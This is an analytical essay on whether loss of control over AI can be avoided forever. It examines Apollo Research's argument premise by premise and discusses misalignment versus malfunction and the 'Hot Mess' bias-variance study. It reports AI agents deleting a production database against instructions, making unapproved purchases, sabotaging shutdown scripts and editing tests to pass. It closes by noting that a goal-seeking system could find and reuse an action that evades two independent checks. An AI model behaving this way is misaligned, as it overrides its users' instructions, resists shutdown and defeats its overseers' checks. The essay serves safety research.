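# Can loss of control over AI be avoided forever once AI systems have broad access?

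## What a "completely safe world" means

Loss of control over AI is an event in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Researchers use the term, and it now appears in enacted and proposed laws, including California's Senate Bill 53 and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, according to Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). Most work on the subject is about making such an event rarer or easier to survive. A separate question is whether people could avoid it forever once AI systems are capable enough to cause it and have broad access to computers, money and infrastructure.

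In the third chapter of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Annika Hallensleben, Alejandro Ortega and Matteo Pistillo describe a "completely safe world" as one where AI systems have everything they would need to cause loss of control, but it never happens. The four wrote the paper at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and unintended goals. They grant that such a world is possible in theory but think it "highly improbable", because it would require that no system ever turns out to be misaligned (to have goals other than the intended ones) and that none ever breaks down in any other way while in use.

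Stix and colleagues discuss the completely safe world only briefly, and their report has a wider purpose. Governments and companies were writing "loss of control" into laws and safety policies without agreeing on what it meant. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes the report as part of a programme to give officials a common understanding of the term and measures they can take before the science is settled. The first chapter clarifies definitions, and the second proposes restrictions that deployers can apply today. Only the third discusses what could happen if those restrictions erode, which Stix and colleagues say is speculation about plausible futures.

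### Three degrees of loss of control

Existing definitions of loss of control disagree about cases that have already happened. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, requires "no clear path to regaining control", and the database case falls well short of that.

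Stix and colleagues read 130 works to find out what people meant when they described loss of control in detail. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and 12 of those were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They charted the 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), then used the chart to define three degrees of loss of control.

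A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples include the wiped database and the purchase OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when a user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can contain it, though perhaps with great sacrifice. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here. At the low end, an AI system hacks into financial systems and steals about $3 billion, by Stix and colleagues' estimate. At the high end, an AI system releases an engineered virus, and they estimate the damage at $120 trillion, assuming the virus kills between 25% and 35% of humanity. Even this counts as "bounded" because the harm has a limit and survivors can recover.

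Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The figure comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to decide which hazards count as national-level events. Stix and colleagues took its $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data and adjusted it for inflation. This was the highest threshold available; the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. They also used a single cost estimate for both axes of the chart, so it cannot show severity and persistence varying independently. A system that nobody manages to switch off but that does little damage has no obvious place in the scheme, and they list such cases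 as a subject for future research.

After that, they use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees, so an endless series of wiped databases would not count as loss of control.

When the four published in November 2025, they knew of no real event above the threshold. A year later, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) described that year's incidents as the first real-world series of bounded loss of control, all beginning with AI agents that companies were running internally. Its co-authors include Stix, Hallensleben and Ortega, who helped coin the term. The definition may have loosened a little, though, since the restated version covers events that "could significantly impact homeland security" and gives no dollar figure. This leaves room for counting an incident by what it might have led to.

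Other writers define loss of control differently, which changes the question of whether it can be avoided forever. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's wording, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and considers only catastrophic cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording, under which there is no clear path back to control.

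Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that Stix and colleagues, like most people writing on the subject, never define control itself. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose some control to ordinary software, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for this has existed for a long time. Never losing control in this sense would be much harder than never suffering a disaster above $1.4 billion.

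### What "broad access" consists of

In an appendix, Stix and colleagues discuss an AI assistant that manages someone's email. Its connection to the mail server is an affordance, a means of acting on the world. Its permissions are the actions it may take with that connection. Suppose the owner lets it read messages and draft replies but not send them. The assistant couldn't send mail without the connection, even if it had permission. But since it does have the connection, only the owner's restriction prevents it from sending mail.

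The third element is the deployment context, by which Stix and colleagues mean what a system is used for and where. The same assistant might sort newsletters for a private person or handle correspondence that would endanger lives if it leaked. The software is the same in both settings, and the affordances and permissions may be too, but a mistake in the second does far more harm. Stix and colleagues call such settings high-stakes and give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. Malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in these settings, but people have less time to respond before one failure sets off others.

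Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the assistant can open the owner's files and send mail, it can leak any document on the machine by attaching it to a message. The appendix suggests limiting the assistant to one folder that only the owner can add files to, or requiring the owner's approval before each message is sent. It also suggests withholding permission to delete messages, since archiving them tidies the inbox just as well and the owner can undo it. By contrast, a system with broad access can take many kinds of action, with few restrictions, in settings where errors have serious consequences.

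### The state of vulnerability and the two routes into it

A state of vulnerability exists when at least one AI system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control if something in it goes wrong. Nothing needs to have gone wrong yet. Stix and colleagues compare this state to sitting on a powder keg.

Society is in a state of vulnerability only if a system has both the ability to do what the scenarios describe and the access it needs, or could obtain that access without further human help. A weak system with broad access to a power grid may cause accidents, but it does not meet this condition because it lacks the ability. Nor does a very capable system behind effective barriers, because it lacks the access. If the system could get through those barriers, however, society is vulnerable even if it has not tried.

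On the first route, people grant the access. They may have misjudged the system, accepted more risk to make it more useful, or felt they had to keep up with a less careful rival. Pistillo and colleagues describe something similar inside AI companies, which are delegating research to agents and giving them access like an employee's, while staff review less than 0.01% of what the agents do.

On the second route, the system obtains the access itself, for example by exploiting a security flaw to reach resources that nobody meant it to have. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that the two routes may work together in practice. With persuasion, for example, a person grants the permission, but only because the system talked them into it.

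### From vulnerability to outcome

A catalyst turns a state of vulnerability into loss of control. For Stix and colleagues, the catalyst is always a malfunction, either misalignment or what they call pure malfunction, in which a system stops working as intended although its goals are fine. They treat a malfunction as necessary but not sufficient for loss of control. For example, a mail assistant that garbles a reply has malfunctioned, but this doesn't cause loss of control.

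The catalyst can arrive at any time between a system's deployment and its retirement. The claim about a completely safe world covers that whole period, while a test before release examines the system only at the start of it.

According to Stix and colleagues, once a state of vulnerability exists, loss of control either happens or never does. If it happens, it may come at once, or it may be "suspended", meaning that it will come but has not come yet. It might be delayed because a system is still accumulating resources or because safeguards are holding. People living through the delay may not know the reason for it, or even that loss of control is coming.

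The possible outcomes branch again, with a different risk, each time developers improve a system, a customer connects it to new tools, or someone moves it from a low-stakes job to a high-stakes one. This is why Stix and colleagues write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

In the first branch, the completely safe world, a state of vulnerability exists but neither bounded nor strict loss of control ever follows. Stix and colleagues are not quite consistent about how many systems this covers. At one point they describe a safe world in terms of a single advanced system that never causes loss of control during its service period, but the word "world" suggests every such system, including the successors of those now in use. Whether loss of control can be avoided forever depends on the broader reading, because one system can complete its service period safely and its replacement can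 still cause loss of control.

### Three neighbouring ideas

A completely safe world is by definition already in a state of vulnerability, so a world in which AI never gets broad access does not count as one. People in a world without broad access might avoid loss of control indefinitely by never entering that state, and Stix and colleagues recommend staying there for as long as possible. A proposal to keep AI systems away from power grids and weapons therefore doesn't dispute the argument, because it aims to prevent the argument's starting condition from ever being met.

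Containment is more confusing because the word can refer to two different moments. If an AI system does damage on a national scale and people eventually shut it down, that is bounded loss of control, and the world is not completely safe, however well the clean-up went. If safeguards stop a malfunction before it does serious harm, loss of control has not happened, but Stix and colleagues would call this suspension, since their completely safe world has no malfunctions to stop.

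Stix and colleagues' terms are not entirely consistent. They define suspended loss of control as something that will eventually arrive, but they also hope for a "perennial" suspension, in which the safeguards hold forever and loss of control never happens. People would then have the outcome of the safe world without its flawless systems.

Low risk is not complete safety either. If the chance of loss of control were one in a thousand each year, decades would probably pass without an event, and the risk in any one decade could fairly be called low. The world would still not be completely safe, because Stix and colleagues require a guarantee that the probability of a catalyst is zero. People in such a world might never lose control, but that would be luck, and nobody could have guaranteed it at the start.

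## The argument, premise by premise

Stix and colleagues argue against expecting a completely safe world in a few paragraphs that rely on claims from earlier in the chapter. They don't number their steps, so this division into eight steps is one reading of the text. The argument assumes that society is already in a state of vulnerability.

1. Loss of control needs a catalyst, meaning a malfunction of some kind.
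2. In a state of vulnerability, a catalyst is enough to cause loss of control.
3. Every catalyst is either misalignment or a pure malfunction.
4. So people keep control forever only if neither ever occurs.
5. Researchers may not solve misalignment.
6. Pure malfunctions are often unknown until they happen, so an AI system is unlikely to get through its whole service period without one.
7. Nobody can show in advance that no pure malfunction will occur.
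8. When people can't rule out such a harm, precaution tells them to assume that it will happen.

The wording of some steps varies in strength. Stix and colleagues call loss of control without a malfunction "implausible", then conclude in the next sentence that a malfunction is a "necessary condition". They write that the conditions in a state of vulnerability are "sufficient" for loss of control once a catalyst arrives, but elsewhere they call it "likely". In Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a single catalyst "could realistically trigger" it. The list uses the strong versions because step 4 doesn't follow from the weak ones.

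### Three conclusions

Stix and colleagues conclude that a completely safe world is highly improbable, that nobody could prove in advance that the world was safe, and that people should therefore act as if control will eventually fail. These three conclusions need different premises, although they are easy to mistake for one.

The claim that safety is improbable needs premise 4, which requires that no catalyst ever occur, and premise 6, which makes that requirement hard to meet, but it doesn't need the claim about misalignment. A safe world must avoid both misalignment and pure malfunctions, and the chance of avoiding both is never higher than the chance of avoiding either one. If there were a 5% chance of never having a pure malfunction, the chance of a safe world would be at most 5%, even if researchers had solved alignment completely. Stix and colleagues reason the same way when they write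 that pure malfunctions would remain "even if the alignment problem were solved".

The claim that nobody can prove safety also needs premise 4, but combines it with premise 7 instead of premise 6. Someone might expect engineers to make AI systems so reliable that a serious malfunction probably never happens. That person would reject the first conclusion but could still accept that no one can guarantee safety in advance. Stix and colleagues seem to treat this claim as a fallback. After writing that most pathways end in loss of control, they add that "at the very least" nobody could give a meaningful assurance in advance that it won't happen.

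The advice to act as if control will fail depends on the absence of proof and on the precautionary step in premise 8. It doesn't depend on the claim that safety is improbable, since people take precautions against many things they don't expect. But Stix and colleagues phrase the advice in two ways. In the argument itself, they recommend assuming that the state of vulnerability "does eventually lead to" loss of control. At the end of the chapter, they recommend acting as if it "could materialize, but has not yet". The second is a much weaker assumption. Homeowners who buy fire insurance assume that their house could burn down, and they would make very different plans if they assumed it would.

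### Whether the steps follow

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 1, though it appears to. If loss of control needs a malfunction, then flawless systems guarantee safety, but the claim that *only* flawless systems guarantee safety depends on premise 2. Similarly, if a fire needs a spark, a room without sparks will never burn, but to conclude that a room with a spark will burn, one has to add that a spark is enough.

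Disproving premise 1 would refute the argument but make the outlook worse, whereas disproving premise 2 would improve it. If premise 1 is false, people can lose control while every system works as intended. Chin and colleagues suggest something close to this, arguing that control can fail through a bad interaction between its different aspects, with no single aspect clearly to blame. That would make a safe world harder to reach, because even perfect systems wouldn't be enough.

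Premise 2 is also a problem for Stix and colleagues' hope of a "perennial" suspension. If safeguards can contain every malfunction, malfunctions need never lead to loss of control, and premise 4 is false as stated. If a catalyst is enough, perennial suspension is impossible unless no catalyst ever arrives. The most natural repair is to say that a catalyst is sometimes enough. The argument then requires that catalysts keep arriving until one gets past the safeguards, which is a claim about frequencies as well as logic.

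Premise 3 is safe from this kind of objection because Stix and colleagues define a pure malfunction as any malfunction that isn't misalignment. The two categories cover every malfunction, just as "red" and "not red" cover every car. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the same technique for events in which AI kills all or almost all humans. They sort these events into five pathways, according to whether a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or no one intended the killing, and they call it "tautological" that survival requires preventing all five. A list like this covers every case but doesn't show how likely each one is.

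The most serious gap comes from the ambiguity of "malfunction". Premise 2 is believable only if the malfunction is grave, because a mail assistant that garbles a reply doesn't endanger a country. Premise 6 is most believable if any malfunction counts, because almost every complicated program goes wrong at some point in years of use. If premise 2 used the grave meaning and premise 6 the everyday one, the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain would rest only on the near-certainty of small faults.

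Apollo Research's summary closes this gap by requiring only the absence of malfunctions "that could act as catalysts". This describes the requirements for safety better, but it makes premise 6 harder to defend. Supporters of the premise must now show that an AI system is unlikely to avoid *grave* malfunctions throughout its service period, and a long record of minor malfunctions is only indirect evidence for that.

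Stix and colleagues' reason for premise 6 doesn't settle the matter either. They argue that malfunctions are often "unknown unknowns", whose nature people learn only afterwards, and infer that the chance of never having one is slim. But not knowing what form a failure would take doesn't show that one is likely. It is a good reason to doubt a guarantee, so it supports premise 7 better than premise 6. The summary gives a more useful reason to expect failure, which is that freedom from all relevant unknown failures is "a standard that no complex technology has yet met". People can check this claim against the history of other technologies.

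### From one system to all of them

Stix and colleagues support premise 6 with a claim about "a given AI system", but they need a conclusion about every system in use now or later.

The inference from one system to all systems is valid. If no system ever causes loss of control, then this particular system doesn't, so the first can't be more likely than the second. If one system has only a slim chance of staying free of catalysts, the chance that all systems do is no higher.

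The argument could rest on a much weaker premise. Suppose each system had a 99% chance of completing its service period without a catalyst, and the systems failed independently. The chance that 100 systems would all do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 systems it is below 1%. So even if a critic showed that each system is very reliable, that would not show that the world is safe. These figures depend on the independence assumption, however. Many deployed systems may be copies of the same model with the same flaws, and if they all fail or all hold up together, 500 copies could carry little more risk than one.

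*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes a similar argument and spells out the step from one system to many. They doubt that humanity could survive for thousands of years by monitoring powerful AI systems and switching off dangerous ones, because most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch. Small risks from different systems in different places then add up, unless they are perfectly correlated. Cappelen and colleagues call the need for near-perfect safety the "Perfection Barrier". Their subject is the destruction of humanity or the loss of its autonomy, which is much narrower than loss of control in Stix and colleagues' sense, but the reasoning from one system to many is the same. Their argument requires only a small risk from each system, whereas Stix and colleagues assert a large one.

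Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who replied to *AI Survival Stories*, points out that the precautionary principle can support opposite conclusions depending on how many decisions people consider at once. One more deployment adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle is likely to favour it, but all deployments together may carry enough risk for the principle to forbid them. She argues that nothing in the principle determines which scope is right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics, but they answer that each year of development also makes further development more likely, and that a careful decision-maker would take this into account.

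This matters for Stix and colleagues because their argument is about the world as a whole, but they address people who make decisions about particular systems. A company could agree that some AI system will one day cause loss of control and still have no reason to think its own next release will.

### Counting branches

At the start of the chapter, Stix and colleagues write that in a state of vulnerability "the majority of pathways would eventually lead to" loss of control, and that only "a small minority" stay safe. These proportions come from a diagram, not from an estimate of probability.

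The diagram gives a state of vulnerability three possible end points: immediate loss of control, loss of control that is suspended until later, and no loss of control. Two of the three are bad, but that doesn't show that loss of control is likely, because the count depends on how finely whoever draws the diagram divides each possibility. The same method would show that a picnic will probably be wet, since it may rain in the morning, rain in the afternoon or not rain at all. Dividing the safe branch into worlds with flawless systems and worlds with lucky ones would produce two good end points and two bad ones, without changing anything about AI.

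The diagram starts again whenever a system or its circumstances change, so the share of end points that are safe keeps shrinking. If each change leads either to losing control or to carrying on, ten changes produce eleven end points, and only one is safe. But if the chance of losing control at each change were one in a million, the safe end point would have a probability of about 99.999%.

Perhaps "majority" loosely means that most of the probability lies on the unsafe side. The sentence would then restate the conclusion, and the diagram would offer no support for it. Stix and colleagues say in the introduction that they do not estimate the risk quantitatively.

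Cappelen and colleagues also divide the future into branches, but they assign each one a probability. They list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

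For each of the four ways, they estimate the chance that it works if the ones before it have failed. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the risk. If each way had a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be one in sixteen. A reader who disagreed with this result could say which of the four numbers was wrong.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who replied to Cappelen and colleagues, objected that their method may omit some ways to survive. They concede that it therefore gives an upper bound on the risk rather than an exact figure, though they doubt that the bound is far too high. The diagram of Stix and colleagues avoids this weakness because its two outcomes, that loss of control happens or that it never does, cover every possibility. For the same reason, the diagram doesn't help anyone judge how worried to be.

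A similar problem affects the line that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless someone can guarantee that the probability of a catalyst is zero. This is true of any probability above zero, whether one in six or one in a billion, so it is equally true of driving a car. The line also conflates having no guarantee of zero risk with having some risk, though a risk could be zero without anyone being able to show it. It expresses the absence of proof well, but showing that control will probably fail requires knowing roughly how large the risks are, how many times people take them, and whether they shrink as the technology improves.

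### What "never" rules out

Because bounded loss of control counts as loss of control, one multibillion-dollar theft by an AI system could be enough to make the world no longer completely safe, even if people recovered and nothing like it happened again.

This makes the conclusion easier to accept. Over a long enough future with many powerful systems in use, it doesn't seem strange to expect at least one accident of that size. It also makes the conclusion less dramatic, since someone can accept it and still think human extinction very unlikely. Readers who take "loss of control is practically inevitable" to mean the end of humanity have in mind a much stronger claim than Stix and colleagues defend.

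If Pistillo and colleagues were right to describe the past year's incidents at AI companies as bounded loss of control, then a completely safe world is no longer possible. The first conclusion has come true, but whether extinction can be avoided remains open. If those incidents count only because of what they might have led to, then whether bounded loss of control can be avoided is also still open.

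The premises would have to be about extinction to support a conclusion about extinction. A catalyst would have to be enough to kill everyone, and AI systems would have to be unlikely to avoid malfunctions that grave. Stix and colleagues don't argue for either premise. They even suggest that the literature contains so few detailed extinction scenarios because there may not be many ways for extinction to happen. They also note that a scenario can cascade from one degree to another, so the risk of bounded events isn't wholly separate from the risk of extinction, but how often such cascades would end in extinction is a further question.

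"Never" also excludes some futures that most people would be glad to have. An AI system might cause a limited disaster, after which governments remove the access that made it possible and control is secure from then on. Cappelen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing nuclear accidents and the *Hindenburg* disaster as cases where an accident held back a technology, but they doubt that such lessons last for a thousand years. Still, a world like this would fail Stix and colleagues' test for complete safety while avoiding the outcome that people fear most.

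### The premises that carry the weight

The three conclusions depend mainly on four of the eight premises. All three depend on premise 2, that a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, because without it safeguards could keep the world safe even when systems fail. The claim that safety is improbable also depends on premise 6, read as a claim about grave malfunctions across all the systems in use. The claim that nobody can prove safety also depends on premise 7, and the advice to plan for failure depends on both premises 7 and 8.

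## Misalignment and pure malfunction as two kinds of failure

Stix and colleagues took their two kinds of catalyst from two official documents. The European Union's code of practice traces loss of control to "misalignment with human intent or values", while the International AI Safety Report lists loss of control among "risks from malfunction". To reconcile the two, Stix and colleagues treated misalignment as one kind of malfunction and called the rest "pure malfunction".

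Stix and colleagues define a misaligned AI system as one whose goals, and therefore behaviour, differ from what people such as its developers and deployers intended. They mention several possible causes. Developers may specify a goal badly, or the system may learn a different goal from the one they meant to teach. The system may also start to seek things like resources because they help with almost any goal.

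A pure malfunction is typically an error or software failure caused by something nobody knew about. Stix and colleagues count ordinary unreliability as malfunction too. They accept that misuse or hostile inputs could trigger either kind of failure, but leave the details out of their report.

Only the definition of misalignment mentions goals, so classifying a failure requires knowing what the system was pursuing, if anything. Incident records often don't show this.

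### Four cases

Stix and colleagues' own example of a pure malfunction involves "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of the tokens, or chunks of text, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could read. When users asked what the string referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues attribute this to the token being so rare that the model never used it. The case is easy to classify as a malfunction because no plausible goal would lead a model to explain "distribute". But the error did no more than puzzle users, so it is far from being a catalyst for loss of control.

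The coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing is harder. Its behaviour was clearly not what the user intended, but that doesn't show that its goals were wrong. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways in which an agent could come to do something like this:

- It read the instruction early on, but after thousands of further tokens the instruction no longer influenced what it did.
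- It never checked whether the action was dangerous, though one question or one command would have told it.
- It took everything relevant into account and went ahead anyway.

Forgetting the instruction or failing to check looks like a pure malfunction, while going ahead anyway looks like misalignment. To tell them apart, the post suggests rerunning the task and repeating the instruction just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaves, it had lost track of the instruction. The post also suggests giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes probably come from the agent's values.

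The post predicts that most cases will turn out to be forgetting, but it presents no data. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), an analysis of more than 3,100 runs by AI agents, offers some indirect support. It found that planning errors and forgetting became the main obstacles as tasks got longer. However, those runs were attempts at benchmark tasks, so they provide little evidence about why an agent would do something destructive.

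In the third case, a software fault produced a misaligned model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue text with positive sentiment, using a reward based on human ratings, when a change to their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The model then learned to produce what people rated lowest. A flipped reward would usually lead to incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that normally keeps a model's output close to natural language. With both signs flipped, the text stayed fluent, and the paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training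 and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The training code malfunctioned and produced a model that competently pursued the opposite of the intended objective. By Stix and colleagues' definitions the model was misaligned, because the definitions classify the state of an AI system rather than the cause of that state. This complicates their view that pure malfunction is the risk that would remain if researchers solved alignment. Developers would still have to implement even a complete theoretical solution without a bug like this one.

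Training data can contain similar faults. Many developers train models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls flipped labels "ubiquitous" in such data. Most individual flips presumably do little harm, but the experiments in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggest that a small amount of bad data can have wide effects. Researchers fine-tuned a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, on 1,000 pairs from one subject area that favoured the harmful answer. Its preferences then reversed in seven other areas. The researchers chose those pairs deliberately, so the result shows how far a data fault could spread but not how often it happens by accident.

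In the last case, developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests, and the agent learns to edit the tests instead of fixing the program. This is misalignment, because the developers wanted a working program and the agent learned to pursue a passing result. Yet the agent does what its training rewarded, and the mistake was in the choice of reward. An agent could also overwrite a test file through clumsiness, a pure malfunction with the same result. One run wouldn't distinguish the two, but clumsiness would be a poor explanation if the agent edited the tests in nearly every run where this helped it pass.

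### Gaps and overlaps

By definition, every malfunction is either misalignment or pure malfunction, never both, but a single disaster may result from both together. For example, a misaligned system might do damage only because the software that monitors it crashed. Calling this disaster either "misalignment" or "pure malfunction" would leave out one of its causes.

Both definitions also depend on what people intended, and people may intend different things. A developer might want a shopping assistant to give impartial advice, while the shop that deploys it wants it to favour the shop's own products. Whatever the assistant does will differ from what at least one of them intended.

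Sometimes the instruction is at fault. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave AI models a series of problems to solve and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like a goal of self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that this behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models may simply have interpreted an unclear instruction in a way that nobody wanted. In that case, it isn't obvious that they malfunctioned, though the consequences could be just as bad if such a model were running a power station.

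A system may also have no stable goal to be misaligned. Graham and colleagues studied models that other researchers had made misbehave on purpose by training them on a narrow kind of bad example. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another AI model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. One of the models had learned to write insecure code. When they asked it who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. When they asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, it claimed in one answer to want maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. Its behaviour was certainly not what a developer would want from an assistant, but it's hard to name the goal that differs from the intended one. (The training had also damaged the model's abilities, reducing its accuracy on school-level maths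 problems from 94% to 78%, so some of the contradictions may reflect general confusion.)

### Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can't yet read an AI system's goals directly, but they can repeat a task and see whether the system fails in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method to study whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They did the study in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The LessWrong post on the three ways of failing was a response to this study.

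They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and gave it the same task repeatedly. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so 0 means all the error is consistent and 1 means all of it is inconsistent.

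Suppose three coding agents each attempt a task many times, and ten automatic tests check every attempt. Agent A always fails the same three tests. Agent B fails each test in 30% of its attempts, and Agent C fails each test in 1%. For each test, the bias is the gap between the agent's pass rate and a perfect pass rate of 1. Agent B passes each test 70% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the two add up to its error of 0.30.

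| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same three tests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| B: fails each test 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| C: fails each test 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only Agent B might succeed if run again. Agent C is by far the most reliable but has the highest error-incoherence, which describes what a model's errors are like rather than how many it makes.

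Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 samples per question unless they noted otherwise.

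Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were either less consistent or about as consistent as those of smaller models, and Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, as if they learned the correct target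 before they learned to move towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues also found ways to make errors more consistent. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging is little help when an agent's actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database, because the agent can't repeat them and average the results. Telling models to think for longer also made errors slightly more consistent, except with Sonnet 4. But this effect was much smaller than the increase in inconsistency when a model happened to think for longer on its own.

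"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. The study's summary gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### How much the study can show

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The method also needs a known correct answer, because it measures bias as the distance from that answer. When Hägele and colleagues asked open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not whether they leaned towards something harmful. A hidden goal would be even harder to measure.

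Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were mostly the right ones, which leaves out an important kind of misalignment. They point out that bias has two parts. A model may fail to meet its training objective, or the objective may differ from what its developers wanted. The test-cheating agent and OpenAI's model with the flipped reward are both examples of the second. They worry that where objectives are badly specified, the second part will come to dominate as models become more capable, because better models will pursue the wrong objective more accurately. They therefore recommend more work on cheating and badly specified goals, even though they think random failure is likely.

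The forum user RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. In ordinary English, an incoherent system can't pursue a goal effectively, but a nearly perfect system can have high error-incoherence, as Agent C does. RobertM also argues that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability, so it doesn't always reveal an unwanted tendency. A weak model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has high bias, but it isn't misaligned in any worrying sense. One of the researchers replied, accepting some of the criticism and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

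Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about length. It argues that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more answers than a short one, which can justify only one or two. Longer attempts would then differ more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still be real, but weaker evidence about how AI systems work.

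Graham and colleagues object more broadly that a perfectly coherent model can also vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They chose 175 questions to avoid both problems and put them to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some from 2026. On average, the models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency, applied to Hägele and colleagues' own data, show the opposite trend with model size. But the 175 questions were short and the models weren't carrying out long tasks, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of length. The claim about size now looks doubtful, while the claim about length has held up better, though the cause of that effect is unresolved.

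An error that varies from run to run may still come from a weakness that engineers can find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a collection of agent runs, between 20 and 200 steps long, in which people identified the first mistake. It concludes that failures on long tasks are "characterizable".

Bias and variance therefore don't correspond neatly to misalignment and pure malfunction. If a model explained "distribute" every time a user asked about "SolidGoldMagikarp", the error would be all bias, but nobody would call the model misaligned. Conversely, a misaligned agent might steal money by a different method each time, so measuring its actions would show variance, while measuring the outcome would not.

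### Aimed and random failure

The distinction between misalignment and pure malfunction matters mostly because a misaligned system may be pursuing a goal. If a safeguard blocks one route, the system can look for another, and its copies are likely to share that goal. A pure malfunction can also do great damage, but the system doesn't select a harmful outcome over the many harmless ones or keep trying to cause it when a safeguard gets in the way.

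Suppose a company has two independent checks on an AI agent, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. A random mistake will get past both about one time in 10,000. That figure doesn't apply to a system that is trying to get past the checks, because its actions aren't a random sample. It only has to find one action that both checks miss, and it can then use that action repeatedly.

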